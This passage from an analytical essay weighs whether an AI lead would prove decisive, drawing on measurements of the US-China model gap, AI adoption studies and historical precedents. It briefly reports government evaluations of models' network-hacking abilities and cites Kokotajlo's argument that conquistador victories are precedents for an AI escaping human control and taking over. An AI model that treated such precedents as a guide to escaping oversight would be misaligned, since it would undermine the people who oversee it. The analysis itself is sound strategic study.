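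### Whether takeoff would be fast enough

The argument about market share works only if AI speeds up research enough to turn a lead of a few months into a large difference in capability. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. A six-month lead would equal a year and a half of progress at the old pace if three years of progress happened in one, and five years if ten happened in one.

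Both figures are far below the 30-year lead in Kokotajlo's comparison with the industrial era. But AI has recently improved much faster than industrial technology did, and a year and a half of progress could separate a model that helps researchers from one that replaces them. A lead of that length could be decisive in Aschenbrenner's hacking scenario, but it would be much less useful to a country that first had to build factories.

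Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Their answers were forecasts, made without any automated labs to observe.

The evidence from 2026 makes a fast takeoff a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that one has begun. Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent chance of fitting three years of progress into one applies only once AI can do all the research. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance of that by 2030 would put the overall chance at about 30 percent, and the chance of fitting ten years into one at about 10 percent. The best sign that AI was close to being able to do all the research would be a lab producing each better model in less time than the last, without using more chips or people.

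## Measurements of how long a lead lasts

Even a fast takeoff would help the leader little if its rivals began their own at almost the same time. Several organisations have measured how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### How researchers measure a lead

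Most published figures count the months since the frontier first reached the follower's current score. A project by yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as an open one and counts the time between their releases. In June 2026 this method put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's score of 51 in March. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and the method doesn't show how long a Chinese developer would take to reach that score.

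The argument about market share depends on that second interval. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calls it the forward-looking gap and the usual measure the backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap can only be forecast until the follower catches up, but past cases give some idea of its size. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched it about seven months later, in December, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis's scoring.

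To combine many tests into one score, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from exam marking. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. From the pattern of successes and failures, it estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI measures capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Scores at the frontier have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

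News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October.

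A gap in test scores doesn't measure a lead in time, and it shrinks when the test becomes too easy. On one set of science questions in CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90 percent. The gap was only six points, but DeepSeek's model got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months in data through the end of 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

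The gap between open and closed models looks smaller. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured an average lag of four months since January, compared with three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. However, the average difference in score was 8 points, and the frontier gains 14 points a year. Open models improving at that pace would need about seven months, rather than four, to reach the current frontier.

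The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. The model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a web page. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledged that the model trailed both of them overall, and Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, also ranked it third behind them. Estimates by scaling01 show how much the length of the lead depends on how it is measured.

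| Measure applied to Kimi K3 | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Backward-looking, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Backward-looking, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Backward-looking, trend lines fitted to Epoch's index | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, time for China to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 11 (range 8.7 to 14.4) |

The Artificial Analysis index heavily weights short coding jobs and tasks for AI agents, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. The projection is less reliable than the other figures because it extends a trend line to a score that scaling01 had to estimate.

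A week after Kimi K3's release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on the model's hacking ability. It gives no lag in months, but Kimi K3 was much less skilled than the best American models. One test had 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their choosing on the target in about 20 of the tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

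The two institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. They called the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven on simulated networks. The lag for open models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

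Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, and they show no steady trend. Graylin's figure of two or three months fits the indices that give more weight to everyday coding, but it looks too low for general ability or hacking.

### What the measurements miss

A developer can choose which results to publish and can train a model to do well on well-known tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included private ones that outside developers could not train on. DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent on a public test of fixing software, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, but scaling01 notes that none covered hacking, long documents or serious mathematics.

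Comparing release dates also misses models that a company has built but not sold. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American labs test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true gap. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so its lag of four to seven months is a poor guide to how soon an open model will match the newer ones.

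Scores also leave out what a model costs to run. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A follower with cheap models could run many more copies for the same money, which might make up for lower quality on some tasks. But these are advertised prices, which a company can set below its costs, and a shortage of chips would limit how many copies a country could run even if the price were low.

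### Leads between laboratories

A country's lead can last even when no single company has one. In spring 2026, the standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2. Two points represent less than two months of progress, and the margins of error were several points wide. Anthropic may have had a somewhat larger lead in private with Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at about 161.

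Two mathematical results from autumn 2026 suggest that the private models of OpenAI and Anthropic were also close in capability. In October each company refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. OpenAI published its refutation on October 26. Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for its own refutation on October 16 without human input. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day.

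These near-ties suggest that keeping a model secret doesn't prevent a rival from building one with the same abilities. The two companies can draw on the same published research and hire from the same pool of people, so they may arrive at similar methods without copying each other. If Anthropic's date is right, its model found the algorithm before OpenAI published anything. Rumours could still have helped, since a company that knows a problem is within reach has a better idea of where to use its computing power.

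However, the releases are a poor guide to the exact size of the lead. A company that has been withholding a result has a strong incentive to publish it as soon as a competitor publishes the same one, so two discoveries made months apart can appear on the same day. Problems that both labs have solved also attract more attention than problems that only one has solved. And both companies are American, so the small gap between them is little evidence of how far behind China is.

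### How followers catch up

Competitors can catch up most easily when research is published. After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Methods for training a frontier model are harder to copy because companies keep many details secret. Still, scaling01 finds that the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. scaling01 thinks one reason may be that followers know which direction to go in.

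Another possible reason is distillation, which can include using a stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such efforts to Chinese labs, but scaling01 cautions that outsiders don't know how much they helped. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. That is plausible, since a copier can't learn to write attacks from a model that refuses to write them. If so, distillation may close the gap faster in office work than in the abilities that matter most to an army.

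People who change jobs take knowledge with them, which probably does more to keep American labs close to one another than to help China. Kokotajlo expects leaks to decline once AIs do most of the research. But The Next Web reports that Stanford's index shows a steep fall in the number of AI specialists moving to the United States, so China may be keeping more of its own specialists.

Stealing a finished model's parameters would close the gap in one step. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would fall behind again unless it could improve the model or steal the next one. Published measurements would not show the theft if the thief kept the model for its own research, as a government probably would.

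Followers also need compute. Chinese developers have rented American chips in foreign data centres, and some now use Chinese chips. Gul reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. LongCat shows that a lab can build a competitive product without Nvidia, though popularity on OpenRouter doesn't prove frontier ability.

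### What could widen the gap

The best evidence that these channels matter comes from efforts by American companies and officials to narrow them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. A new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

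A longer wait between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is no further behind at release than the last. Suppose each Chinese model comes out five months behind the frontier, and the frontier advances steadily. With a release every six months, the lag grows from 5 months to 11 before the next model arrives, and averages 8. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 17 and averages 11. If the delayed models also came out further behind, the average lag would be longer still.

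Other Chinese developers could shorten the wait. Gul counts dozens that train competitive models, so one company's delay need not hold back the whole country. But a chip shortage or better defences against distillation would affect many of them at once.

A leading company could also keep its best model for its own research. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, and they may not know what it can do. But the company would give up revenue, and an American lab that stopped selling its best model might lose customers to a competitor that didn't. A developer therefore has to choose between protecting its lead and winning market share, as Davidson's leading country did when it considered selling robots abroad.

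### Sacks on clustering models

In August 2025 Sacks argued that the close contest between models had discredited predictions of a rapid takeoff. In a post that the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted as Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, Sacks wrote that people who feared AI had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others "in the dust". Instead, he said, the leading models scored about the same, were developing different strengths and kept overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff. He added that the race was "highly dynamic" and could change, a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also quotes.

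Sacks's observation is evidence against the view that a takeoff was already under way in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because the theory predicts that a leader will pull away only after AI has taken over most AI research. Sacks wrote that models needed heavy prompting and that people had to check their output, so by his own account AI had not reached that stage. As long as people do most of the research, use similar chips and read the same papers, their models should perform similarly whether or not a takeoff comes later.

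Clustering matters for the premise that a lead will last. If the top labs are still within two months of one another when AI takes over the research, the leader will have a head start of two months at most. That makes dominance by a single company less likely, unless research then speeds up so much that this lead is enough.

Sacks was less relaxed when a Chinese model joined the cluster. After Kimi K3 came out, he called its scores "concerning" and warned that America could lose the race by regulating AI too heavily, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. This is consistent with measuring success by market share, because if models are nearly equal and no takeoff is coming, price and availability decide who wins customers.

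### A six-month lag at two speeds

In the table's hypothetical scenario, a follower stays exactly six months behind. The frontier first advances at its recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and then AI speeds up progress tenfold for both sides.

| | Today's pace | Ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year | 14 | 140 |
| Difference in score with a six-month lag | 7 | 70 |
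| Lag that leaves a difference of 7 points | 6 months | 18 days |

A seven-point gap is slightly smaller than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and a customer might ignore it if the weaker model were cheap. A seventy-point gap is more than twice the one between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, which came out three years apart. Nobody knows whether the index would still be meaningful at scores that high, but the weaker model would hardly be a substitute for the stronger one.

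The gap grows while only the leader has accelerated. In those six months the leader gains 70 points and the follower 7, so the gap grows from 7 points to 70. It stops growing once the follower accelerates too. From then on, the leader would be best placed to use its advantage for as long as the follower stayed six months behind.

The lag might shrink from six months, however. If the follower needs that long to get chips, build data centres or steal secrets, faster research may not help it much. But if it already has AI nearly as good as the leader's, its research will speed up almost as soon as the leader's does, and the gap could stay close to 7 points. The lag would then fall to about 18 days, too short for the leader to build new weapons or factories before the follower had the same AI.

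## Studies of AI in use: how much capability becomes output

A country that leads in AI has to turn its lead into goods, services or weapons before the lead ends. The best evidence on how quickly that happens comes from software development, where AI is most capable and people adopted it early.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Matching within the same year would have been less reliable, because some developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

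The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to agents that complete whole tasks alone. The table shows the tools' combined effect.

| Stage of work | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
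| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The extra software doesn't seem to have led to more use. New apps became more common on three of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. MIT Sloan's summary of the study also reports no matching increase in downloads or user reviews. Either many of the new apps were poor or people take time to find the good ones. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

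*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a single software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, and the company did not limit how much AI its developers could use. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had other causes, and the cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

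The company handled the extra code partly by having AI check it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The steady rate of reverted changes is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal code that becomes hard to maintain years later.

The time this took matters as much as the size of the gain. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept growing with experience, so the company needed ten months to reach its goal. An organisation that needs that long to get the full benefit of a new model may still be learning to use it when a rival four to eight months behind gets an equivalent one. However, the models also improved during those ten months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of experience.

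### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose that writing code takes up half of a developer's time, and AI reduces it to no time at all. The developer can then spend all day on the other half of the work and finish at most twice as much. If AI did the same for 90 percent of the work, output could rise tenfold. At 99 percent it could rise a hundredfold, and the limit disappears only when AI does everything.

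The calculation assumes that every release needs the same amount of each kind of work. In reality, plentiful code might make up for some of the missing review. Demirer and colleagues express the effect of a gain at one stage on output at the next as follows:

Output multiple = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is how many times more the earlier stage produces with AI, and θ is how heavily the next stage depends on that output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and is zero when the two must be used in fixed proportions. The GitHub data suggest a value of 0.25, so plentiful code is a poor substitute for human effort.

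With that value and a θ of one half, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26 percent if people kept spending the same time on it. If the time they saved let them double their effort there, output would rise to about two and a half times its original level. The gain shrinks further at each later stage, so a small improvement close to release can be worth more than a huge one in writing code.

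### Adoption and profits across the economy

Other industries are less far along. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6 percent said yes in the survey covering late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3 percent the previous November. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, puts the share at 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees.

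Other measures give much higher figures, partly because large firms use AI more. By September 2026 more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of firms reported using AI, while about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Weighting firms by number of employees raises the Census figure for that winter from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

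Measured effects are small so far. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7 percent of firms in a Census supplement from the same winter said AI had not changed their employment. But most of those firms were not using AI. If only firms using AI reported a change, roughly a quarter of them did, with increases about as common as cuts.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

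The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of these, 80 percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added to their organisation's operating profit (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). That share had not changed in a year, although models had improved a great deal and more organisations were using them widely. Only about 6 percent reported a large effect.

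Profit is an imperfect measure of what a country gains from AI. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Still, if an economy were about to grow by tens of percent a year, larger effects than these would probably appear somewhere in the surveys.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to remain gradual even if it keeps improving quickly. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people will answer for. AI has sped up the building, but a team still has to work out what users need and take responsibility for the result, and both require people who understand the system.

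Earlier research put the share of developers' time spent coding at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent. If coding took no time and the rest of their work took as long as before, developers would produce between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly, including in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI brings benefits and dangers when people deploy it, not when a lab develops it. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the delay in replacing it harms everyone involved. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improving AI would face the same obstacles, because improving its own design cannot remove limits in the outside world.

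If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country could build the most capable AI in the world and spend years waiting for its economy to make use of it. But two of the obstacles they describe may be weaker in a race between great powers. Today's AI is too unreliable for companies to release important code without checking it, but better models could change that. Societies can also choose to keep people accountable through law and policy. Narayanan and Kapoor present this partly as a recommendation, and a government might ignore it if it thought its security depended on moving first.

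### AI that replaces organisations

People who expect a decisive lead can reply that all these studies are of AI helping people inside organisations designed by and for people. The argument about market share concerns AI that could do every job in a company, or start new companies instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise. In Demirer and colleagues' own model, gains can be unlimited once no stage needs a person. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation could also raise output far more than all earlier automation did, so modest gains today don't rule out enormous ones later.

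AI seems to do better where there is less to reorganise. Yotzov and colleagues found more use of AI at younger firms. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code collections started since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain could not be distinguished from zero. Amazon's cloud business used what Willison calls a huge swarm of agents to write a program that imitates its services for testing. The agents made 29,684 commits in three weeks, but the GitHub data suggest that commits greatly overstate finished output.

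A company run entirely by AI would still need customers, permits and machinery. The apps that attracted no additional use show that producing more is not enough if nobody wants it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that even with unlimited computing power, human labour remains necessary if there is one essential physical task that machines cannot do. AI-run organisations could therefore take over software long before they could run a steel industry.

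Research labs and hacking units have fewer of these problems because they can use what they produce without finding a buyer. Bottlenecks might disappear there first, although Google had found no significant acceleration of its own AI research by October 2026.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Rising adoption fits both views, so a Census figure of 50 percent would settle little. Other observations would be more informative.

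| What to observe | If AI mainly assists people | If AI can replace organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases and use | They keep lagging far behind code | They begin to rise as fast as code |
| Human checking | People keep checking important work | People stop checking, and failures don't increase |
| New companies | They hire as they grow | Companies with almost no staff take business from large ones |
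| Adjusting to a new model | It takes months or years | It takes days or weeks |

The fall in human review at the company He and colleagues studied is a small step towards replacing people, but people there still decided what to build. If releases stay about 30 percent higher while models become much better at writing code, the normal-technology view will look stronger. The GitHub study and He and colleagues' data both predate the leading models of autumn 2026, so repeating both studies now would be a useful test.

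Business surveys could miss the most important change, which would be AI running companies without employees. The Census figures cover only companies that have employees.

### How fast armed forces adopt AI

The US military has rolled out AI assistants to its staff very quickly. In December 2025, when the military had 80,000 AI users, it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI models. The platform had 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and 1.7 million by September, in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, says many tasks now take days instead of months. But user counts don't show how often people use the platform or what they achieve with it, and the quality of the work was still unclear, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026).

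New weapons arrive much more slowly. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, which found that the average time to deliver a capability in the Pentagon's major weapons programmes has risen to more than 12 years. In a letter to Congress, GAO (2026) called the department "alarmingly slow in delivering capabilities". The average delivery time is more than six times the two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for.

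That average covers large programmes in peacetime. A government could field a hacking tool much sooner, and it could suspend procurement rules in an emergency. The figures therefore weaken the case for a lead that depends on new ships and aircraft more than they weaken Aschenbrenner's hacking scenario.

### Use at home and sales abroad

If AI spreads slowly, a country that uses it well at home could gain more than a country with better models. RAND calls this kind of contest a "diffusion marathon". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI raises output by 30 percent wherever firms use it fully, and the follower's AI by 20 percent. If the firms using it produce a quarter of the leader's output and half of the follower's, the leader gains 7.5 percent and the follower gains 10 percent.

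It is unclear whether the United States or China is ahead in using AI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares conflicting figures. In a 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese, though China would still have more than twice as many users. China also had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024, which could help it use AI to make physical goods.

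A country can get these benefits without selling AI abroad or even supplying its own. CSIS gives the example of Airbnb, an American company that uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. This use counts toward China's market share, but Airbnb benefits from the cheaper service.

But a slow transition gives revenue from foreign sales more years to pay for research and data centres, so the evidence for slow adoption also strengthens the case that foreign customers matter. If AI could run whole organisations, both foreign sales and adoption by existing firms would matter less, because the leader could set up new organisations and would mainly need enough chips, electricity and machinery to do so.

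## The historical record of technological leads

AI that can run whole organisations doesn't exist yet, so both sides also argue from older technologies. Writers who expect a decisive lead cite wars and conquests that a better-equipped side won quickly. Those who think adoption matters more cite the industrial revolutions, in which new technologies took decades to change the balance of power between countries.

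### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. It did not dominate the Soviet Union in those four years. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks superintelligence will create a situation "unseen since the advent of the atomic era", in which those who have it completely dominate those who don't.

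Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives yearly estimates of the American arsenal. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament group CNDP India, has the same figures for the monopoly years and adds Soviet ones.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 |
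| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 |

The American estimates are probably too high. The same table lists 31,982 warheads in 1965, but the U.S. government (2014) puts the all-time maximum at 31,255, in 1967. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the official counts for 1946 to 1961, which the government released in 1993, are also lower, at about 50 warheads in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

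The United States won few concessions with its nuclear monopoly. At a conference in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but the Soviet foreign minister gave up nothing. The following year the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It supported a Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal.

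One reason is that the arsenal was small and hard to use. Crews needed days to assemble a bomb, and few aircraft could carry one. Bombing Soviet cities might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start an atomic war over anything less than a major attack, and Stalin could see that. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin deliberately avoided looking intimidated so that Washington would not press harder. The bomb may still have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever wanted one.

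Espionage helped end the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. If so, espionage shortened the American lead from six or seven years to four. This supports Aschenbrenner's demand that AI labs guard their secrets, though better security would only have delayed the end of the monopoly.

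Measured in years, the American nuclear lead kept growing after 1949. On the estimates in the two tables, the Soviet arsenal was about five years behind the American one in 1953, when it had 120 warheads, and about seven years behind in 1962. The United States still had eight times as many warheads in 1962, but the Soviet Union by then had enough to do terrible damage in return, so the extra American warheads were worth much less. A country that trails in AI might likewise need only enough capability to deter an attack. In that case, the length of the lead would matter less than whether the follower had reached that level.

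The bomb also shows that a country can reach the frontier of a technology without customers. The U.S. government paid the full cost of the Manhattan Project, about $2 billion at the time. A government could in principle do the same for AI if it were willing to replace the money that now comes from sales and investors.

### The Gulf War of 1991

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how much a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally need three to five times as many troops to dislodge such a force, but the American-led coalition, which barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and between 20,000 and 50,000 for Iraq, and says the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed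 more than 3,000. He attributes the victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and sights that let tank crews see farther at night and in dust storms.

He doesn't mention that the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. That doesn't weaken his case much, because the bombing also depended on better technology. A more serious problem is that the Iraqis fought badly.

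The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone cannot explain why the coalition lost so few people in the 1991 Gulf War. Some US Marine units attacked in older tanks or lightly armoured vehicles and also had very low losses. Iraqi units made basic mistakes. At the battle of 73 Easting, the Republican Guard failed to post lookouts far enough forward to warn of the American approach. It also sheltered its vehicles behind heaps of loose sand, which gave away their positions and could not stop a tank shell. In a computer simulation of the battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided such mistakes or if the Americans lacked their best equipment.

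Biddle concludes that the new weapons were so deadly because the army facing them made these mistakes. He argues that a more skilful army with the same old equipment would have hidden better and lost less. If he is right, a lead of 20 to 30 years over a competent opponent is worth less than Aschenbrenner's figures suggest. AI might also widen the gap in skill by helping with planning, training and command, but the leader would then have to change how its forces fight as well as give them better weapons.

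Even with this advantage, the United States got only part of what it might have wanted. In 1991 the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 American forces overthrew him within weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents. Iraq never closed the technological gap, but the United States still could not govern the country as it liked. The 1991 campaign also relied on bases in Saudi Arabia, and other countries paid most of its cost.

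The comparison with AI depends on how many years of ordinary military progress AI would compress into one. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in under a decade implies a little over ten. At ten to one, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. The gap of four to eight months in most recent comparisons of American and Chinese models would be worth only about three to seven years of military progress. A lead of a few months could match the coalition's advantage only if progress were much faster than Aschenbrenner's forecast implies.

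### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a huge territory with a fairly modest technological advantage. Kokotajlo was mainly thinking of an AI that escapes human control, but the same reasoning could apply to a country.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés captured the city a little over two years later. By the final assault he had between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule, and about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, who made up roughly 1 percent of his army. Smallpox had also spread through the region, killing many people on both sides and causing chaos.

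Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was even larger than the Aztecs', but it was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro got close to the emperor by promising peace, took him hostage in an ambush and gave orders through him. He later allied with some Inca generals to take the capital. One of his puppet rulers then rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, 40 years after the ambush.

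Kokotajlo doesn't think technology was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. When readers objected that he had underrated disease, he added that such takeovers might be possible only in times of chaos. He withdrew this concession after reading three long histories of the subject, though he warns that he is not a historian.

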